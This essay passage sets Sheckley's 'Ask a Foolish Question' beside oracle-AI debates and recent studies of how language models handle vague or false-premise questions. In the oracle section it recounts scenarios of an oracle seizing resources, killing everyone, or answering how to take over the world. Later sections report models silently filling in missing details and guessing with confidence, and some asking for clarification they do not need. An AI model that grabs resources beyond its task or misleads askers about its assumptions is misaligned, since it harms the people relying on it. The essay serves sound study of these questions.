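People have compared Sheckley's story with real machines mostly in blog posts and comment threads, rarely for more than a few sentences. In a 2008 blog discussion of Stecher's "Perfect Answer", a commenter recommends "Ask a Foolish Question" as the much better story, but the blogger is more interested in what Stecher's Oracle suggests about scientific simulation models. Sheckley's story doesn't appear to be a standard reference in AI safety writing. The closest link there is a comment thread about an imaginary problem-solving box.

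### Search engines

The most detailed comparison is jsbookreader's complaint about Google, which has roughly the opposite fault to the Answerer's. The Answerer can't look past the words of a question, whereas Google kept doing so. The blogger was searching for "Mother Job", a folksy character who supposedly invented the recipe for a cough medicine called Liqufruta. Even with the name in quotation marks, Google returned 143,000 hits, swamped by phrases like "a mother's job". Excluding "mother's job" reduced this to 40,800.

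Google Books gave stranger results. The blogger suspected that the character was based on a real woman, Eleanor Job, an army wife who tended the wounded at the Battle of Quebec and was nicknamed "Good Mother Job". Searching for "good mother job" gave 7 hits, most irrelevant. Adding "eleanor" should have narrowed the results, but it gave 28 hits, all about her. The blogger could find Eleanor Job properly only by already knowing her first name, and quotes Sheckley's closing line at this point.

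jsbookreader accepts that the same feature is helpful when somebody types "hsow me pitchers of kitons". The trouble is that Google has to guess which searches contain mistakes, and an unusual name can look like one.

### Precise questions

The post *Asking Precise Questions* on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, describes a box as smart as a million Einsteins working together for a century, which can solve only precisely specified problems. One commenter half remembers a story in which a space traveler questions a fabled oracle and learns only that knowing precisely what to ask gets you most of the way to the answer. Someone else supplies the title and Sheckley's name. Another reply doubts the moral, guessing that people will eventually reach a tipping point where answers to precise questions let them describe more and more things precisely.

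The box has a clearer rule than the Answerer. The user supplies a program that scores any proposed solution, and the box finds the best-scoring solution it can. This rules out "find me a program that plays Go well", because nobody has said how to score playing well, but it allows a request for a program that beats one particular Go program despite a nine-stone handicap.

But the allowed request isn't quite what the user wanted. A program could beat that opponent by exploiting a quirk in its play, but play badly against everyone else. Question specification means stating a question fully enough that a correct answer is the one the asker needs, so a precise question can still be badly specified. Sheckley's visitors don't reach this problem because they never ask a valid question.

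### The oracle AI debate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle AI", according to LessWrong's reference page *Oracle AI*. The idea is appealing because an oracle should have fewer ways to do damage. According to the same page, Bostrom and his colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg examined the proposal at length and cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than AI systems free to act.

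In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, argues that an oracle would need goals to decide how to think. He is answering the common claim that it wouldn't need them because it would "just answer questions". An oracle has to pick one answer out of all possible responses, choose efficient methods and gather the right information, and none of this happens by accident. He thinks people overlook this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, even though it takes a brain, a watch and a willingness to answer.

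Neither Yudkowsky's post nor the LessWrong reference page mentions Sheckley, so the parallels with the story are not theirs. The most obvious parallel is that the Answerer has a goal, since it is eager to answer questions. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful system with such a goal could be very dangerous. One of his examples is a universe filled with tiny users asking tiny questions that are quick and easy to answer. LessWrong's page adds that an oracle might convert everything outside its box into computer hardware to answer more accurately, killing everyone in the process.

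The Answerer already knows everything, so it has no use for more hardware. But it badly wants valid questions, and it could presumably get them by breeding better questioners. Instead it sits on its planet and mumbles. Sheckley has given it a strong desire that it never acts on, and Yudkowsky thinks a designer can't assume a machine will behave that way.

Yudkowsky next worries about whether the oracle would consider how its answers affect the world, and care about those effects as its users do. A commenter on his post imagines someone asking how to take over the world and getting an answer that works. The Answerer's replies are too unhelpful to be dangerous in this way, unlike those of Stecher's Oracle.

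Yudkowsky also considers telling the oracle only to answer the programmers' questions "the way the programmers meant them". He objects that this phrase isn't a natural category. The physical world contains sounds and keystrokes, and a superintelligence might divide it up in ways that don't match the programmers' ideas at all. The Answerer has almost exactly this difficulty with "life", but it notices the mismatch and stops, while Yudkowsky fears a machine that carries on with its own version of the instruction.

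Yudkowsky argues that building an oracle that works as people imagine would require solving most of the hard problems that the proposal was meant to avoid, though he doesn't claim that nobody could build one. For example, an oracle that could correctly answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" would already need a correct account of what the right thing is.

### Safe questions

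In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research center at Oxford University, asked LessWrong's readers to suggest such questions, and many of the replies discuss how hard they are to find. One reader says even "What is 1+1?" might be unsafe, because the oracle could use every available resource to check that arithmetic is consistent. Another thinks this is silly, since nobody would build a product that would use up the universe to add two numbers. A third suggests limiting the oracle to 100 kilowatt-hours per question. The objections are that the oracle could use that energy to create something else to do the work, and that nobody has defined what counts as energy "consumed".

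One reader proposes asking the oracle which question the asker should ask, with "should" defined by the asker's own values. Someone replies that the oracle could truthfully name that same question. The reader then asks for the answer to the question that should be asked, and gets "42", which is more of a joke than a refutation. Another reader notes that the circularity matters much less if the asker gets several questions. Lingman and Morran had hours to ask theirs, and "Which question should we ask?" would have been at least as good as most of what they tried, although the Answerer might have found fault with "should".

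Another suggestion is to test the oracle's honesty with questions whose answers are already known, because it can't tell which ones are tests. Lingman would struggle to do this because nearly anything he could check would be a fact of human physics or biology, and the Answerer would probably reject the terms. The visitors could hardly tell an honest machine that can't answer from a hostile one that withholds answers.

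Only Sheckley's account of the Answerer's thoughts shows readers that it is honest and wants to help. Its good intentions make the story a clean example of poorly specified questions, rather than of deception or hostile aims, which account for most of the worries in the replies to the institute. The visitors would leave with almost no answers even if they could prove that the machine was honest and on their side.

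### Three ways to handle "What is death?"

The Answerer could have responded to "What is death?" in at least three ways.

The Answerer could refuse, as it does in the story. Its reply, "I cannot explain an anthropomorphism", is true and doesn't mislead anybody about death, but it is little use to a dying man.

The Answerer could reply literally that death, as humans normally use the word, is the permanent end of the processes that keep an organism alive. But Lingman is a biologist and already knows this. Worse, the Answerer considers death partly a false idea, and a literal answer would leave the false part uncorrected.

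The Answerer could instead repair the question and answer the repaired version. Lingman might want to know what changes in a body when it dies, whether he will experience anything afterward, or what larger thing life and death belong to. His earlier question about what life is part of suggests he means the larger thing, but his failing heart suggests he is asking about his own death. If the machine chose wrongly, he would get a true and possibly magnificent answer to a question he didn't mean to ask, and he might not realize it.

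A LessWrong post uses a trip to the dentist to argue for repairing questions. Someone asks for the best way to get there, and the literal answer is a certain road at 6:30 p.m. But the dentist is sick and the appointment will be cancelled, so a helpful answerer would say that instead. The post also argues that a sufficiently capable answerer would have mentioned the cancellation before anyone asked, and that people would gradually stop asking questions. Yudkowsky had already asked why an oracle would need human questioners if it knew what they should ask.

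For now, the post advises answerers to stay fairly close to the question, because askers often know things about their situation that the answerer doesn't. This seems right, and jsbookreader is an example. Repairing a flawed question makes a machine much more useful, but it also lets the machine decide what the asker meant.

Even though the Answerer knows everything, it may still face this trade-off, because Lingman may not have had a definite meaning for it to know. He might settle on one version of his question only after hearing the options, and his choice could depend on how the machine described them. A machine that silently picked a version would then be making up his mind for him.

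The machine can help by stating which question it is answering, so that the asker can object. It could also ask a clarifying question, such as "Do you want to know what happens to the body, or what happens to you?" The Answerer comes closest to this when it asks the eighteen to rephrase, but it doesn't tell them what was wrong.

### Language models and the "opposite" claim

A commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* thought an all-knowing oracle was less likely than a powerful forecaster that would predict the next symbol in a stream. Developers begin by training a language model on a similar task, then train it further to answer questions helpfully. People now ask these models all kinds of badly posed questions.

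In March 2025, a member of a mailing list for users of the Emacs text editor posted a link to Sheckley's story during an argument about large language models. Jean Louis (2025), in *What was ever truly innovated by some of Large Language Models?*, replied that there were parallels, "though in opposite way". Jean Louis doesn't fully explain the contrast, but adds that plenty of easily found knowledge was missing from the models' training. Jean Louis also complains that no model had ever said "I don't know", and wonders why they don't ask for more information when they need it. The contrast is presumably that language models answer questions despite having much less knowledge than the Answerer, which knows everything but answers almost nothing.

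In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by removing the main thing that each of 142 factual questions referred to. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They gave both versions of each question to five models that anyone can download and run: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super.

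When information was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. The error rate was not higher because some of the shortened questions still gave strong clues. About three quarters of all wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think". The models usually filled in the missing information without saying so. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

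The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told each model to answer "accurately and concisely" and didn't mention asking for more information. The two raters also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers at first, and the team had to relabel 247 replies. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument that ordinary tests teach models to guess in the same way, because asking earns nothing and a guess can only raise the score. The Answerer would score very poorly on such a test, since it answers only valid questions.

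Older models asked for clarification even less often. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for instance, depends on which film version the person means. Most of the models could often recognize an ambiguous question if told to look for ambiguity. When given only the question, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

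Some newer models instead ask for clarification they don't need. *LHAW* (2026) studied AI agents doing long tasks with details missing, and let them put questions to a simulated user. Among the trials where the agent asked something, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38%. Google's Gemini models were the most likely to ask for too little, in 31%. Language models do sometimes ask, but they still seem poor at judging when to.

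### False presuppositions

A question can also be complete and still assume something false, as some of the visitors' questions did. In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models to explain why a question has no answer. If a model is asked which animal is on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy, it should say that the object on top looks like a fruit.

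Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested larger models on roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with evidence. The models included GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, two sizes of Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS 20B. They compared each model's replies with and without extended reasoning.

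With reasoning, the models failed to challenge between 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of the false claims, and between 37% and 70% when the requests were most insistent. Those requests are a harsh test, since somebody who demands a supportive article has more or less said which answer they want. Every model still challenged more than half of the false claims on average, so "opposite" is an exaggeration here. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

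Making a model challenge more claims can also lead it to reject true ones. Reasoning raised the share of false claims that the smaller Qwen model handled correctly from 55% to 67%, but its score on true claims fell from 77% to 70%. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) likewise found that, across four sets of questions and several model families, methods that caught more false presuppositions also tended to "correct" more true ones.

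Wang and colleagues checked 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found false presuppositions in only about 13. In one of their tests, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly rejected 93.7% of false presuppositions but accepted only 76.3% of true ones. Suppose 100 people each ask a question with one presupposition, and 13 of these are false. At those rates, the model would rightly correct about 12 people and wrongly correct about 21. The test used artificial questions, some about obscure facts, so the rates for everyday questions could be quite different. But when Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% figure, just answering the question did better than every method designed to catch false presuppositions.

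Repairing a question does help when the repairer knows what the asker wants. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, estimated that between 16% and more than 50% of the questions in several standard tests were underspecified. When they rewrote these questions to add the missing information, keeping the official answers the same, the models' accuracy consistently improved. They describe this improvement as an upper bound, since a model talking to a real person has no official answer to use in choosing the right rewrite.

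The Answerer would have a big advantage over all these models because it would never mistake a true presupposition for a false one. If its builders had let it untangle its visitors' questions, it could have corrected the visitors without the false alarms that Wang and colleagues measured.
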